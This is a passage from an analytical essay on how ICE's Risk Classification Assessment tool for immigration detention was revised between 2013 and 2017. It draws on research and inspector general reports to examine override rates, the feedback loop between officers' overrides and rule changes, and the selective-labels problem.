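The 2014 changes made the tool harsher in some ways and more lenient in others. Drug possession (other than marijuana) and domestic violence counted for more, and it took fewer points to reach the medium or high public safety band. But petty theft and illegal re-entry counted for less, and family ties lowered the flight score further. The tool also began recommending release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight risk. This mix fits the early figures, in which supervisors had been both harsher and more lenient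 than the tool.

ICE reported that overrides fell to 7.6% between January and August 2014. It credited both the August 2013 and January 2014 changes, so some of the fall probably came from correcting the recommendations in expedited removal cases. The rate can also fall without supervisors agreeing with the tool more often, if the tool stops making recommendations in cases where they used to override it. In 2014, for instance, people with a low public safety score but a high flight risk moved from "detain, with bond" to "supervisor decides".

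A lower override rate also does not show that the RCA had become better at judging risk. The inspector general found that ICE did not check how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release. ICE replied that the RCA's main purpose was to make decisions consistent, transparent and in line with policy. By that standard, fewer overrides could count as success. But the tool still labelled people as low, medium or high risk, and Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had changed the labels because people rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes.

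### Changes that came from policy

The table shows the override rate across the tool's revisions. The figures from 2015 onwards count officers' written objections, which a supervisor could reject, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 and January 2014: closer to officers' decisions | 21.9% | 7.6% |
| February 2015: new enforcement priorities | 7.6% | About 4%, rising to almost 14% by October 2016 |
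| June 2017: no more release recommendations | Almost 14% | Officers followed detention recommendations slightly less often |

The 2015 revision followed President Obama's announcement of new deportation priorities, which included recent arrivals. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 now got 14 flight risk points, and 9 were enough for a high rating. If two people had no criminal record and no family in the country, but one crossed the border in the last week of 2013 and the other two weeks later, the tool would recommend releasing the first and leave the decision on the second to a supervisor. Evans and Koulish reasonably object that the date alone does little to predict who will flee. The revision also ended bond recommendations, so "detain" now always meant detention without bond.

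In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) study 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and argue that ICE repeatedly edited the RCA to suit its officers. The memo is direct evidence of this for 2014, but their argument is weaker for 2015 because ICE's guide to the new scores lists them beside the president's priorities.

In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the release recommendation. The best recommendation Luis could now get was a referral to a supervisor. Officers may have had some part in this change too. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined New York cases and report that officers began rejecting the tool's recommendations in February 2017, which they say led to the June revision. The timing fits, but officers and headquarters could both have been responding to the new administration. Unlike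 the 2014 changes, this one can't be explained as an attempt to match officers' decisions, since officers were still releasing some people.

### How the tool changed decisions

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the 2017 change to measure its effect. The people in ICE custody are unlikely to become much more dangerous from one week to the next, so an abrupt fall in releases probably comes from the tool. (An order to detain more people, issued at the same moment, would look the same.)

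Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still override the tool and order a release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

In 2014 supervisors' decisions led to a change in the tool, and in 2017 a change in the tool altered their decisions. Together, these effects form a feedback loop. Suppose the RCA recommends release for 100 people with similar records, and supervisors detain 60 of them. Because of this 60% override rate, headquarters changes the recommendation to "detain". If no supervisor changes their mind, 40 people are still released and the override rate is 40%. But if the new recommendation halves releases, as the 2017 change did, only 20 are released and the override rate falls to 20%. The records would then show supervisors agreeing with detention 80% of the time, although they would have detained only 60% of these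 people if the tool had not recommended it. Any further revision based on those records would partly reflect the effect of the previous one.

### When overrides are worth learning from

An override is useful training data if the official had relevant information that the tool lacked, or spotted a mistake in its rules. Both could easily happen with the RCA. It did not consider conditions in a person's home country or the person's eligibility to stay in the United States. Evans and Koulish also found an apparent coding error that treated people who had violated a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not put them in that category. An officer would have been right to override that recommendation, and ICE should have corrected the error for everyone.

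Other overrides reflect an officer's mood or politics. Koulish and Calvo found that objections rose and fell while the rules stayed the same. Under the version in use from 2015, officers objected more often on Thursdays than on Fridays, and objections roughly tripled as the 2016 election approached. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump. Over the surrounding six weeks, officers objected in 26% of the cases that the tool rated as a low risk to public safety, but they objected in 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. There were only about 115 such cases a day, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But a tool revised to match that week's decisions could have become permanently harsher because of a brief reaction to political news.

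Koulish and Calvo also found that officers objected more often to low public safety ratings than to high ones. The rates were 32.6% and 17.8% in an early version of the tool, and 20.3% and 1.7% in the later one. The researchers call this gap punitive bias, but it could also arise if the tool underrated some people's risk. The gap measures harshness in general and isn't broken down by nationality or ethnic group, so it can't show whether the RCA learned to treat one group worse than another. That comparison is worth doing because supervisors see each person's country of birth on the review screen.

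Criminal courts provide better evidence on the quality of overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

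If ten such judges each made 100 overrides, only about 100 of the 1,000 would come from a judge worth imitating. As with a predicted judge, averaging would not remove any tendency the judges share, such as detaining more people after a widely reported crime, and this could easily outweigh the one good judge's overrides. A developer would do better to find out which judges' overrides improve results and learn only from those.

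That requires data on outcomes, but there are none for people whom officials detained against the tool's advice, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate those missing outcomes. According to the inspector general, ICE was not tracking even the outcomes it could have observed.

The finding about bail judges may not fully apply to ICE. Those judges were departing from an algorithm that predicted misconduct, but ICE has produced no evidence that the RCA's points predicted anything, so its officers may have had more mistakes to correct. Even so, when ICE revised the rules in 2014, it had no way to tell which overrides corrected the tool's mistakes and which reflected officers' habits.

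### The RCA in 2025 and 2026

According to Hausman (2025), the RCA never recommended release after the 2017 change. But officers don't always use it. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a second inspector general's report, from June 2024. In fiscal year 2023, ICE carried out no assessment for 33% of the people it detained. The Newark and New York offices completed all their required assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. No office had been responsible for the tool since January 2017.

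The inspectors recommended a formal policy on when to use the RCA and how to justify departures from it. They said they would close the recommendation once ICE documented its new procedures, and they have since closed it.

The lack of a release recommendation also limited what the 2024 review could find. Over two fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the RCA had recommended detaining, or about 3%. Inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers had not properly justified 71% of them. They could not have drawn a matching sample of people detained against a recommendation to release them, because the tool no longer made any. If ICE used its override records to revise the rules again, those records would include cases where officers had been more lenient than the tool, but none where they had rejected a recommendation to release someone.
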